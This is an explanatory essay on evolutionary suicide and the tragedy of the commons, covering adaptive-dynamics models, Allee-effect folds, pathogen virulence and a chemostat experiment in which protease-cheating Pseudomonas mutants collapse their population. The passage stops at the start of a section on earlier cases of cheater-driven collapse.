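# Evolutionary suicide and the tragedy of the commons in biological populations

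## What do biologists mean by a tragedy of the commons and by evolutionary suicide?

In a tragedy of the commons, competition among individuals reduces a resource they share and so lowers the group's average success. The phrase comes from writing about human herders, and evolutionary biologists now also use it for trees, insects, bacteria and viruses. Evolutionary suicide is the most extreme outcome, in which natural selection favours traits whose spread drives a viable population extinct. Both can arise without greed or any other intention, because natural selection depends on how well individuals do compared with one another, and a population can decline while some of its members keep doing better than the rest.

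### Relative and average success

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many surviving offspring they leave (roughly, their fitness). Variants that leave more descendants than their rivals make up a larger share of the next generation, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, separates the two parts of success in a short formula. Let x be an individual's competitiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be the average competitiveness in its group. The individual's success is then

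w = (x/y)(1 − y).

The fraction x/y is the share the individual wins from its neighbours. The term 1 − y is the group's output, which falls as members put more into competing. Suppose the average y is 0.2, so a typical member gets 0.8. A member with x = 0.3 takes 1.5 times the typical share and gets 1.2, assuming the group is so large that one member hardly changes the average. Its descendants inherit the higher value and spread. Once everyone is at 0.3, everyone gets 0.7, and a variant at 0.4 does better than the rest. Each increase benefits the individual that makes it, but as the increases spread, the typical member's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6. Under this formula, the decline can continue until output reaches zero unless some further force, such as kinship within the group, ties the individual's fate to its neighbours'.

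Selection for fitter individuals can produce a less fit population. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, explain this by separating selection's direct and indirect effects. Selection directly raises average fitness in the current environment. But as the population's traits change, it also alters that environment, for instance by eating more of the food, and this can lower fitness by more than the direct gain.

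### The pasture

In *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so each of them has reason to keep adding animals. Hardin took the scenario from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on a common were so "puny and stunted".

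An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss can be. Nine herders share a pasture. Each chooses an amount of grazing g and earns g(20 − G), where G is the total grazing by all nine. Each unit of grazing is worth 20 − G, which falls as total grazing rises. Together the herders earn G(20 − G), which reaches its maximum of 100 at G = 10.

A herder who looks only at his own earnings will graze more than a ninth of 10. If the other eight graze 2 each, 16 in all, he earns g(4 − g) by grazing g, which is largest when g = 2. So when all nine graze 2, no herder can earn more by changing alone. The total grazed is then 18, each herder earns 4, and together they earn 36.

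| What the herders do | Total grazing | Each earns | All nine earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine split a total of 10 | 10 | 11.1 | 100 |
| Eight keep to that split, one grazes 5.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 (the eight), 30.9 (the one) | 80.2 |
| Each grazes 2 | 18 | 4 | 36 |
| Eight graze 2, one grazes 3 | 19 | 2 (the eight), 3 (the one) | 19 |

In the second row, the herder who breaks the agreement nearly triples his income while the group loses a fifth of its total.

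The last row shows how choosing differs from evolving. A herder who wants income would not go from 2 to 3, because his earnings would fall from 4 to 3. But his neighbours' earnings would fall to 2, so his share of the total would rise. Suppose the earnings are offspring who inherit their parent's grazing habits. If all the offspring compete for nine places on this same pasture, the heavier grazer always gains share, and selection raises g until the total reaches 20 and the pasture yields nothing. If the offspring instead scatter at random over a great many pastures, selection stops at 2, because a herder's offspring then compete with the whole population and harming eight neighbours brings no advantage. How far the tragedy goes therefore depends on who competes with whom, as well as on how fragile the pasture is.

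### Three kinds of commons

Organisms can ruin a resource that existed before they used it, such as a pasture, or something that exists only because of how they behave. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) distinguish three kinds of commons in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*.

One kind of commons is an external resource. For phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, this resource is the supply of bacteria. Strains that exploit their hosts more heavily can displace less virulent strains, and if the phages become virulent enough, they destroy the bacteria they all depend on.

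The shared resource can also be a good that individuals make by cooperating. Yeast cells produce invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into sugars the cells can use, and neighbouring cells benefit from it too. A cell that makes no invertase saves the energy needed to produce it but still gets sugars from its neighbours' enzyme. Biologists call such a product a public good and a cell that uses it without producing it a cheater.

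The remaining kind is a good that exists only while individuals refrain from conflict. Trees competing for light are an example. A taller tree shades its neighbours, but growing taller takes resources that could have gone into seeds. When all the trees grow taller, none gets more light than before and each has less left for reproduction. The supply of sunlight is unchanged, but the trees have lost the benefit of not having to invest in height.

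Competition leads to a tragedy only if the effort spent on winning lowers the group's total output. If one plant took all the light from another and then produced as much as the two would have produced without competing, the pair would have lost nothing. One behaviour can also involve two kinds of commons. Some bacteria, for example, release toxins called bacteriocins against others of their own species. Releasing the toxin also kills the producer but spares immune members of its clone. A group would do better if no cell made the toxin, so making it is a failure of restraint. However, an immune cell that leaves the toxin-making to its clonemates is free-riding on their cooperation.

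Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, object to so broad a use of the term, arguing that using up a common resource differs from failing to contribute to a common good. Economists separate the two by rivalry, meaning whether one user leaves less for the next, and Dionisio and Gordo find a matching biological difference in how much competition within the group matters to fitness. Their objection is fair, but individuals gain at the group's expense in all three kinds, and the broad usage does little harm as long as one keeps asking what the group stands to lose. Trees that grow needlessly tall waste a lot of timber, but the wood survives, whereas phages that kill every host can no longer multiply.

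Rankin and colleagues also distinguish between component and collapsing tragedies. In a component tragedy, competition lowers the group's success but stops before the resource or the group disappears. In a collapsing tragedy, the resource disappears entirely, and so does the population if the resource was essential. The nine herders who graze 18 units are in a component tragedy because they have lost 64 of a possible 100, but the pasture still feeds them. At 20 units, the tragedy becomes a collapsing one.

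Social insects show both kinds of tragedy. In *Melipona* bees, more females become queens than is best for the colony, which is harmed but survives. Among Cape honey bees, workers may stop helping and reproduce for themselves, and the colony can collapse for lack of workers. Rankin and colleagues recommend measuring how bad a tragedy is by comparing the group with one whose members all have the same interests, though they admit that "zero selfishness" can be defined in many ways. In about half of the cases they collected, something prevents the tragedy altogether. Nearly all the others are component tragedies. Only two entries describe a collapse, one in microbes and the other a theoretical prediction about fish. This is weak evidence that collapse is rare, because a collapse tends to destroy the population that a biologist would have studied.

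### What counts as evolutionary suicide

Evolutionary suicide occurs when selection within a viable population favours traits whose spread drives the population extinct. "Viable" means the population could have persisted had the traits not spread. The definition excludes several other kinds of extinction, some of which look superficially similar.

In evolutionary suicide, or self-extinction, a population adapts and the adaptation makes it unable to persist. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review by the mathematician Kalle Parvinen, presents this as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinction, in which a species evolves too slowly to cope with a change such as a cooling climate or a new predator. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* (2013) describes a mixed case called "evolutionary trapping", in which a population keeps pace with a changing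 environment and its adaptation leads it into evolutionary suicide.

A build-up of harmful mutations also differs from evolutionary suicide. In a small population, chance can make a mutation common even though it lowers survival. The population then shrinks, which strengthens the effect of chance, and more harmful mutations accumulate. Both processes have an internal cause, but in this one the harmful traits spread despite selection against them.

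A population can also poison itself without evolving. Bacteria in a closed flask may release waste until the liquid kills them, even if every cell is genetically identical. Hardin treated human pollution as a commons in reverse, where people put something harmful in rather than taking something out, and his account doesn't require heritable traits to change. In principle, an experimenter could distinguish this kind of extinction from evolutionary suicide by returning the ancestral type to the same conditions without the new variant. If the ancestors persist, evolution caused the extinction, but if they die too, the population would have died out even without evolving.

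Some extinctions are harder to classify, such as when selection makes a population small and a bad winter then wipes it out. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, give the example of animals that fight over territory. The fighting reduces the number of animals an area can hold, which raises the risk of extinction without making it certain. It seems best to keep "evolutionary suicide" for cases where the favoured trait itself makes persistence impossible, and to describe the others as cases where selection made the population more vulnerable to extinction from another cause.

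### From Haldane to Hardin

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin applied Malthus's doctrine of population "with manifold force" to animals and plants, because they do not restrain their breeding. But he also wrote, in a line that Parvinen and Dieckmann quote, that natural selection would never produce in a being "anything injurious to itself". In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane attacked a related belief, that selection always makes an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. He thought this was true of a rare and scattered species, but that in a dense one the members compete with each other, and the results may be good for the individual but "ultimately disastrous for the species".

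Haldane's most striking examples were fossil animals that grew enormous horns and spines before they went extinct, though he conceded that such cases were "all somewhat uncertain". His pollen examples were better supported. A plant that always has plenty of pollen available will father more offspring than a neighbour with less, so pine woods produce far more pollen than fertilisation needs. Pollen grains also compete to reach the ovule, and a gene that speeds up the growth of the pollen tube can spread even if it does moderate harm to the adult plant. These examples show that selection can favour waste and damage, but not that a species has ever died out as a result. By 1939 Haldane had also described a version involving resources, warning that a species that was too efficient might destroy its food and starve.

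Other biologists expected evolution to prevent this. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers. He argued that territories and dominance hierarchies exist to keep a population from exhausting its food supply, and that populations without them tend to die out. A 1964 Scientific American article, *Population Control in Animals*, brought the idea to a wide audience. Wynne-Edwards knew that a less prudent individual might prosper within a prudent group, as Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* points out, but he expected selection between groups to outweigh that advantage.

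Most of his colleagues did not think that it would. The British biologist John Maynard Smith recalled, in an interview for Web of Stories, a long talk in Oxford at which he, David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain agreed that the theory was interesting and basically false. The American biologist George Williams made the general case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A trait may happen to benefit a group, Williams argued, but that does not show that it evolved for that purpose, and biologists should look first for an advantage to the individual. Lack's work on birds fits this well. Parents that try to raise too many young leave fewer descendants, because they cannot care for them all, so a modest brood needs no explanation in terms of the common good. (Selection between groups can matter under some conditions, which biologists worked out later.)

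Hardin, writing about human population growth in 1968, cited those same birds to argue that humans are different, because a welfare state removes the penalty for having too many children. He also distrusted appeals to conscience on Darwinian grounds, since people who ignore a plea to have fewer children will contribute more of the next generation than people who heed it. His argument was too strong as a claim about human commons in general. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose research *Tragedy of the commons* summarises, documented many communities that regulated access to a shared resource and used it for long periods without collapse.

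Unlike yeast and trees, such communities can negotiate rules, and they can punish those who break them. After Williams, biologists could no longer assume that evolution would make yeast and trees restrain themselves for the good of the species. Yet most of the populations we can see have not destroyed the grass, prey or hosts they live on. Part of the reason may be that the populations that did so have died out, leaving only the others for biologists to study. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko regard it as an open question how often living things resolve these conflicts and how often they drive themselves extinct.

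## How can natural selection drive a population extinct?

In mathematical models, a population drives itself extinct only if a trait that harms the population keeps benefiting individuals until the population can no longer support itself. This condition is hard to meet because the benefit usually comes from outcompeting neighbours, and individuals in a shrinking population have fewer neighbours to outcompete. A population that declines smoothly towards zero will therefore usually stop short of extinction. Populations that can collapse to zero from a moderate density are in much more danger.

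### Evolution as a series of invasions

Most of this theory uses adaptive dynamics, a mathematical method that treats evolution as a long series of invasions by rare mutants. The analysis starts with a resident population whose members all share one heritable trait value, x, such as the height at which a tree stops growing. Once the population's size has settled, a single mutant with a slightly different value, x', appears. One mutant among thousands of residents has almost no effect on its surroundings, so it faces the shade, food shortage or crowding that the residents have created. The long-term growth rate of its lineage under those conditions is its invasion fitness, f(x', x).

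If f is negative, the mutant lineage dies out. If f is positive, the lineage can spread, and in the simplest cases it replaces the residents. The population then settles again, perhaps at a lower density, and the next mutant competes in the conditions the new residents have created. Repeated replacements move the trait in one direction until selection stops favouring change or the population can no longer hold steady at any density.

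Once a resident population's size has settled, it neither grows nor shrinks on average, so its fitness f(x, x) is zero and a mutant can invade if its own fitness is above zero. Whether it can invade does not depend on the density at which its descendants will eventually settle. A mutant can invade even if its type could never survive alone, as long as residents are still there to support it. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes evolutionary suicide as a process in which mutants increase at first, displace the residents they depend on, and then die out.

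The slope of f as x' moves away from x, known as the selection gradient g(x), gives the direction of evolution. For rare and small mutations the trait changes at the rate

dx/dt = ½ μσ²N g(x),

where μ is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps and N is the density of the residents. Evolution slows down in a small population because fewer births produce fewer mutants.

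### Three fates for a forest

Trees that compete for light can decline in three ways, depending on how their numbers respond to height. Dieckmann and Ferrière review three models of this kind of contest, with height standing here for body size in general. In all three, the larger of two competitors suffers less from the encounter, but its size means it has fewer offspring or a higher death rate.

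Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published a model of evolutionary deterioration in 1994 in which trees evolve to be taller without limit if height brings a large enough advantage and a small enough disadvantage. Each increase in height lowers the number of trees that the land can carry. Density approaches zero but never reaches it, so something else, such as a run of bad seasons, has to kill the last trees. Selection for greater height continues because crowding in the model is relative to what the land can carry at that height. A forest at its carrying capacity is equally crowded whether that capacity is ten thousand trees or ten, so slightly taller trees always have a net advantage.

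In a 2002 model by Fabio Dercole and colleagues, a forest evolves taller trees until its population collapses to a low density. Over a range of heights, the forest has two stable densities, one high and one low. A dense forest evolves towards greater height until the high-density state ceases to exist, and the population then crashes to the low one. At low density, selection favours shorter trees, because a tree with few neighbours to overtop gains little from its height but still uses resources to grow tall. The species survives the crash, but chance events can now drive it extinct much more easily.

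Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, modelled how selection can drive a population extinct. The model of theirs that Dieckmann and Ferrière review includes an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when their population is sparse. A tree in a thin stand might receive too little pollen, for instance. The model multiplies each tree's fecundity by N/(1 + N), so trees at density 1 produce half the seeds they would produce in a very dense stand, and those at density 0.1 produce about an eleventh. A sparse enough stand therefore dies out whatever the height of its trees. At intermediate heights, the forest can also persist at a high, steady density. But if competition favours the taller tree strongly enough, selection keeps increasing height until this steady state disappears. The population then falls to zero because there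 is no lower stable density at which it could settle.

### A public good that fails suddenly

A constructed example, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, makes it possible to follow the whole process by hand. Suppose that the members of a population each contribute an amount x of some public good, such as a secreted enzyme. At density N, a mutant that contributes x' grows at the rate

4xN − N² − x' − 1.

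The term 4xN is the benefit from the good that all the residents together produce. N² is the harm from crowding, x' is what the mutant loses by contributing, and 1 is a background death rate. The mutant's contribution appears only as a loss because, in a large population, it gets back almost none of the good it makes.

To find where the residents settle, set x' = x and the growth rate to zero. This gives

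N = 2x ± √(4x² − x − 1).

The larger value is a stable density, since populations above it shrink and populations between the two values grow. The smaller value is a threshold. Below it, too few individuals produce the good for its benefits to outweigh the burden of producing it, so the population dies out. This decline at low density is an Allee effect.

At the stable density, 4xN − N² equals x + 1, so the mutant's invasion fitness is x − x'. This is positive for every mutant that contributes less than the residents, no matter how far the population has already declined.

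| Contribution x | Stable density | Threshold | Sudden loss that would doom the population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 2.47 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 0.70 | 1.91 | 0.89 | 53% |
| 0.65 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 27% |
| about 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.28 | any loss |
| below 0.64 | none | none | already doomed |

As x falls from 1 to 0.64, the stable density and the threshold approach each other, meet at 1.28 and vanish in a fold bifurcation. Below x = 0.64, the population shrinks at every density. At x = 0.6, the growth rate is −0.16 even at the most favourable density, 1.2. The drop from 1.28 to zero is sudden on the timescale of evolution but may take many generations.

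Selection does not prevent extinction because it can favor a mutant that cannot survive alone. Residents at x = 0.65 hold steady at a density of 1.5, and the last successful invader, a mutant with x' = 0.63, grows among them at a rate of 0.02. A population made up only of this mutant could not grow at any density. The mutant grows by using the residents' enzyme, and it loses that supply as it replaces them.

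*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes the same one-way selection in a more realistic setting, where soil microbes secrete enzymes that release food from organic matter. At a single site with a large population, a mutant that invests more in the enzyme loses more than it gains, whatever the food supply, so selection reduces investment until the population dies out. Researchers can test this prediction directly in laboratory populations of microbes.

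### A contest that stops in time

In a second constructed example, individuals invest in beating each other instead of in a shared product. A mutant that invests x' in competition, in a population that invests x, grows at the rate

2 − x' + 4(x' − x)N − N.

For trees, x' would be the resources a tree uses to build a taller trunk, and 4(x' − x)N would be the light that a taller tree takes from its neighbours. The last term represents ordinary crowding. When all the trees invest the same amount, none gains extra light, and the population settles at a density of N = 2 − x, compared with 2 when no tree invests.

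The invasion fitness is (x' − x)(4N − 1). At N = 2 the second factor is 7, so heavier investment spreads quickly. The factor falls to 3 at N = 1 and to zero at N = 0.25, where evolution stops with x at 1.75. If the population had started with x above 1.75, selection would have reduced it.

The population has shrunk by seven-eighths without any benefit, but it survives. Each individual's gain comes from its neighbours, and when few neighbours are left, that gain no longer makes up for what the individual gives up to get it. A larger gain would let the decline go further, but it would still stop. If the 4 in the formula were 100, the population would level off at a low but nonzero density of 0.01, which might be too few individuals to survive a hard winter.

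In the first example, by contrast, the advantage of free-riding does not shrink as the population declines. A mutant that contributes less saves x − x' at any population density.

### Why extinction usually has to be abrupt

The second example follows a general rule that selection near a critical height leads back from it if density declines smoothly to zero as trees approach that height. Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short argument for this. Just short of the critical height, the land is almost empty, so a mutant's success depends almost entirely on how well its type grows on empty land. Only types on the viable side of the critical height can grow there, so the mutants that succeed are those that lead back from the edge. *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations* (Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2002) proves this for a model of animals moving between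 patches of habitat and describes such a boundary as "evolutionarily repelling".

A fold removes this protection because the population is still fairly dense when it reaches the edge. In the public-good example, no type can grow in an empty environment. The steady state at 1.28 depends on many contributors being present, and once it disappears, no steady state remains between 1.28 and zero.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended the result to a wide class of models. Its scope depends on several assumptions, one of which went unstated until Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, pointed it out. In their account, a population can evolve to extinction only through a discontinuous drop in density if the following hold:

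- The model is deterministic, so that luck plays no part in births and deaths.
- The transition to extinction is local, meaning that the behaviour of the population close to the vanishing steady state is enough to explain it.
- The population reaches the transition at a finite value of the trait. (Matsuda and Abrams' forest approaches zero only as height goes to infinity.)
- A rare mutant still has a well-defined invasion fitness when the resident population is at zero. This is the assumption that went unstated.

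An abrupt drop is necessary but not sufficient, since selection must also push the population towards it. Gyllenberg and Parvinen found that this requires the mutant's fitness to depend explicitly on the residents' trait as well as on the state of the environment. Suppose, for example, that each individual in the public-good model keeps the whole benefit of its own contribution, so that a mutant grows at 4x'N − N² − x' − 1. Residents settle at the same densities as before, and the fold is still at 0.64. But the selection gradient is now 4N − 1, which is about 4 at the fold, so contributions rise and the population moves away from the fold. For similar reasons, Gyllenberg and Parvinen could rule out suicide in a standard family of age-structured models, in which birth and death rates depend on age and overall population size.

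Someone who suspects that a population is at risk of evolutionary suicide would want to know whether it has a threshold density below which it fails, and whether selection still favors the harmful trait when the population reaches that density.

### Where the cliffs come from

Allee effects are the usual source of the folds in these models, and a shortage of mates is only one cause of Allee effects. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) trace the fold in another 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams to the time predators need to eat and digest each catch. A fixed number of predators can handle only so much prey, so the risk to each prey animal rises as the prey become scarce.

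Fishing can have the same effect. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model by Bruno Ernande and colleagues in which a fishery takes a constant weight of fish each year. The fish evolve to mature younger and smaller, and the stock can eventually go extinct. A constant catch takes a growing fraction of a shrinking stock, so it is dangerous even if the fish have no trouble finding mates.

In the dispersal model of Gyllenberg and colleagues, a population can go extinct because too few individuals migrate. The population lives on many patches, catastrophes occasionally wipe out local groups, and only migrants from other patches can refill the empty ones. If leaving is risky enough, selection favours individuals that avoid the danger by staying. When small groups cannot grow without immigrants, or are more likely than large ones to be wiped out, this selection pushes dispersal below a critical level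 and the whole network of patches goes extinct.

### Routes that the theorem does not cover

Boldin and Kisdi found an exception among pathogens. Many models of infection assume that contacts become rarer as the host population shrinks, in which case the disease usually dies out before the hosts do. But some diseases have frequency-dependent transmission, where each host meets roughly the same number of others however few remain. This can happen because sexual partners seek each other out, or because animals in a shrinking herd still huddle together. In models of such diseases, the infected fraction of hosts approaches a fixed limit as host numbers fall. Selection on the pathogen continues much as before, and host density can decline smoothly to zero. At zero density the infected fraction is undefined, so the pathogen's invasion fitness is also undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

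A pathogen can evolve to drive its host extinct by becoming either more or less harmful. In one of Boldin and Kisdi's numerical examples, strains that start out mild settle at a virulence of 0.84, and the hosts survive. Strains that start out highly virulent become milder, and when their virulence falls below 6.25, the hosts die out, and the pathogen with them. Infected hosts live longer as virulence falls, so more of the population is infected at any one time. Because infected hosts in this example breed at half the normal rate, there are then too few births to replace the dead.

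How much this exception matters in practice depends on whether contacts become rare when very few hosts are left, as they presumably must for most animals. Boldin and Kisdi show that if contacts do become rare, the strict form of suicide disappears unless the hosts also have an Allee effect. But by then there may be so few hosts that chance can drive them extinct.

Parvinen and Dieckmann found another route, in which fluctuations destroy the population. In their model, consumers eat a resource that cannot recover from low densities, and a consumer that harvests more intensively always does better. If consumers also harm each other directly, the system goes over a fold of the kind described above. If food alone limits them, the steady state instead gives way to cycles in which consumers multiply, eat down the resource and starve while it grows back. More intensive harvesting makes the swings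 larger. In the case they plot, the resource on its own settles at a density of 1 but dies out below 0.125, and eventually the consumers drive it too low to recover. This transition isn't local, because the steady states do not collide.

Extinction in this second case is surprising because selection is optimizing, meaning that each successful mutant scores higher than its predecessor on one fixed scale. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had ruled out the fold route in a wide class of such models, but the scale here is harvesting intensity, which can increase until nothing is left to harvest. The constructed public-good example also has a fixed scale, since the lower contributor always wins. Its population still goes extinct by the fold route, because the benefit that everyone receives depends on the residents' trait.

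A population can also evolve into a state where the arrival of another species destroys it. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator that competes with its prey for food. In one scenario, the predator evolves a broader diet, which takes it across a boundary beyond which the prey species can establish itself. The predator population does not drop abruptly at that boundary, but once some prey immigrate, the community switches to another stable state, in which the predator cannot survive. A model of the predator alone would not show this extinction.

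Extinction is not evolutionary suicide if it results only from another species' evolution, because the population's own adaptation did not cause it. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a predator whose feeding apparatus has to match the size of its prey. If the prey evolve to a different size, the predator starves.

### What chance adds

Real populations consist of whole individuals, so a small one can die out through an unlucky run of deaths long before it reaches a fold. The last column of the table above shows roughly how this danger grows as the contribution falls. At a contribution of 1, the population survives any shock that kills fewer than 83% of its members, but at 0.65 a loss of 27% is enough to drive it extinct. A bad year would probably wipe out a population before it evolved as far as the fold, and an observer who blamed the weather would be partly right.

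Chance can also drive a deteriorating population extinct. In Matsuda and Abrams' equations, the population never reaches zero, but when Andrea Mathias and Éva Kisdi simulated a related process individual by individual in 2002, the population died out. Dieckmann and Ferrière loosely call such cases stochastic evolutionary suicide.

Selection can even raise a population's average size while making it more likely to go extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière show this with a simple model of a species whose generations do not overlap:

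next year's N = r N exp(−αN).

Here r is the number of offspring each individual would leave without crowding, and α is the strength of crowding. Selection always favours a higher r, and the long-run average population, (ln r)/α, rises with it. But at high r the population overshoots and crashes. With α = 0.01, raising r from 10 to 20 increases the average from about 230 to 300, but reduces the lowest population size from about 93 to about 9.

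But evolution can also reduce fluctuations. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals, such as parasitic mites, that search for uncrowded places to breed. In the model, selection for choosier animals generally made population sizes steadier and only occasionally led to evolutionary suicide.

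Chance can also protect a small population. In the soil-microbe model, random drift can stop cheaters from taking over even though selection favours them, and it can occasionally let a mutant that contributes more spread through the whole site. Because of this drift and the shortage of new mutants, the smallest populations follow selection less closely than large ones, although they are the most exposed to accidents.

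### What the models leave out

To simplify the mathematics, most of these models assume that offspring are clones of a single parent, that mutations are rare and small, and that the population size settles before the next mutant arrives. The last two assumptions matter less for the outcome than one might expect. In the public-good example, a mutant that contributes nothing can invade a population at x = 1. As it spreads, the average contribution falls below 0.64 and the population dies out without going through the intermediate steps.

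Sex and genetic variety can make more of a difference. Dieckmann and Ferrière tested this by simulating a sexual population in which ten genes affect a competitive trait. Based on birth and death rates, a population of identical individuals would number about 1,340 at the trait value that best suits the environment. Competition drives the trait past this value to the edge of viability, where the stable number would still be about 160. A varied population can hover at this edge for a while, because its most competitive members are already beyond it and reproduce poorly, which relieves crowding for the rest. The less variety the population has, the closer to extinction it hovers. If variety in the trait runs out before the population reaches the edge, evolution slows, but new mutations will eventually carry the population over it.

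The models also tend to leave out how the population reached its starting state. If contributing less is always favoured, selection could not have produced the high level of contribution in the public-good example. Some earlier condition must have favoured contributing, such as neighbours being close relatives, and then changed.

Such a change may well trigger evolutionary suicide. Dieckmann and Ferrière discuss a model by Jean-François Le Galliard and colleagues in which highly mobile animals need a lot of mutual help to survive, but their mobility also makes it easy for less helpful individuals to invade. Boldin and Kisdi point to pathogens that have just jumped to a new host species. These may start out very virulent, and as they become milder they can infect enough of the population to destroy it. A rise in the hosts' death rate from an unrelated cause, such as lack of food, can also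 trigger suicide because it favours strains that spread faster and do more damage. A disease that the hosts had been living with then evolves until it kills them all.

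## Have cheating microbes destroyed their own populations?

In a few laboratory experiments, cheaters have spread through a population of microbes and made it collapse, much as the public-good model in the previous section predicts. In others, cheaters spread just as readily but the population hardly shrank, because producers regained the advantage once they became rare. Some bacteria kill themselves off without cheaters, by poisoning the liquid they live in. Comparing these cases gives a fairly good idea of why cheating destroys only some populations.

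### How a secreted enzyme becomes a public good

Many microbes live on food too large for them to take in. A bacterium that feeds on protein, for instance, releases enzymes called proteases, which cut the protein outside the cell into pieces small enough to absorb. The pieces then drift away. In a well-stirred flask, the cell that made the enzyme is no more likely to absorb a given piece than a cell that made none. A mutant that stops making the enzyme therefore gains in the same way as a yeast cell without invertase, as long as enough of its neighbours still make it.

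West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe a simple test for whether a secreted substance works this way. Producers should do better than non-producers when the two grow separately, because only the producers have the substance. When they grow together, non-producers should do better, because both types have the substance but only the producers spend resources making it. Substances from several species of bacteria have passed this test, including digestive enzymes and molecules that scavenge iron.

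Passing the test shows that cheating benefits the cheater, but not that it destroys the population. The usual ways of growing microbes make such destruction hard to see. In a closed flask or on a plate, cells multiply until the food runs out and then stop. Cheaters may end the growth early, but the existing cells remain. To see a population disappear, an experimenter has to keep removing cells, so that the population shrinks if it stops growing.

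### A collapse in a stirred flask

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, did this with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects wounds and lungs. They fed it gelatin, a protein it must digest with enzymes called proteases before it can use it. The bacterium controls these enzymes by quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signal molecule, and when cells are dense enough for the signal to build up, they switch on certain genes. The cheaters were mutants without the gene *lasR*. They cannot respond to the signal, so they make no proteases.

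The first experiment tested the two strains in closed flasks, measuring density by how much light the culture blocks (its optical density). Producers alone reached 0.8, while the mutant alone stayed close to its starting density of 0.05. When the two grew together, the mutant's share rose from 1% to 4.3% in 36 hours, so the strains passed both halves of the test.

The main experiment used a chemostat, a stirred vessel that receives a steady flow of fresh medium while the same volume of culture, including cells, flows out. The vessel held 100 ml and the flow was 12 ml an hour, so the population had to double every 5.8 hours to replace the cells it lost. The bacteria had grown about 40% faster than that in a closed flask, so a healthy population could more than replace its losses.

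The density of two cultures containing only producers dipped when the flow began, then held steady at an optical density of about 0.30. The researchers started four more cultures with 10% cheaters and let them grow for about two days before turning on the pump. Over the next eight days, density fell below the limit of detection in three of these cultures and to about 0.05 in the fourth.

In the three cultures that collapsed furthest, the non-producers' share climbed to about 80% and then levelled off. Quorum sensing explains the plateau. As producers thin out, their signal becomes too weak to switch on the protease genes, so they stop making the enzyme too and the two types grow at nearly the same rate. By then the culture cannot recover, because it is too sparse to make the enzyme it needs to digest its food, and both types wash out. In the previous section's public-good example, selection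 favoured lower contributions throughout the decline. Here that selection weakens before the population dies out, but too late for it to recover.

In the fourth culture, by contrast, non-producers became common for a while and then declined to a low share, although total density stayed very low. Lynn and colleagues suggest that a faster-growing producer evolved late in the experiment. When they added such a mutant to a mathematical model of the chemostat, the non-producers' share fell but the population did not recover. The real culture had dropped below the estimated quorum threshold, an optical density of about 0.094, on the second day of flow. After that, even a fast-growing producer would have been too sparse to make much enzyme.

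The researchers did not isolate this supposed mutant, so the explanation is a plausible guess. They had better evidence of evolution in the other three cultures, where cheaters had become more common than the model predicted. Eight of nine non-producing isolates from the final samples did better alongside producers than the original *lasR* mutant did.

### How close this comes to evolutionary suicide

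The chemostat result has the main features of evolutionary suicide. Producers persist under these conditions when alone, cheaters increase relative to them when the two are together, and the population then collapses. But there are several reasons for caution.

Cultures that fell below detection were not necessarily extinct. Near the detection limit, the vessel still held roughly 100 million cells, and the researchers grew living bacteria from the last samples. In their model, any culture that contains cheaters eventually washes out completely if there is any flow. The real cultures would probably have washed out too, but the experiment ended first.

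The experimenters also added the cheaters rather than letting them arise in the cultures. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that a starting share of 10% may have been too high, because it left little time for helpful mutations to spread among the producers. However, the producer-only cultures generated their own non-producers, which made up 3% of one culture and 5% of the other by the end. Eight days was too short to show whether these would have made the cultures collapse.

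The pump removed the cells, and cheaters left the population unable to replace them. In the model, the population does not collapse if the pump is off, and even a population of pure producers washes out if the flow is too fast. I don't think this undermines the result, because every population loses members somehow, and Lynn and colleagues compare the outflow to death, predation and emigration. But the experiment does not show what cheaters would do to a population with few losses.

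Finally, cheaters may gain an unusually large advantage in this system. In the model's best fit, a dense population of producers loses 61% of its potential growth by making the enzyme, which is near the top of the researchers' plausible range of about 4% to 63%.

### Sinking mats and missing spores

Lynn and colleagues cite two rare earlier cases, both from 2003, in which cheaters caused a collapse. In each case, the bacteria share a structure that they build together.

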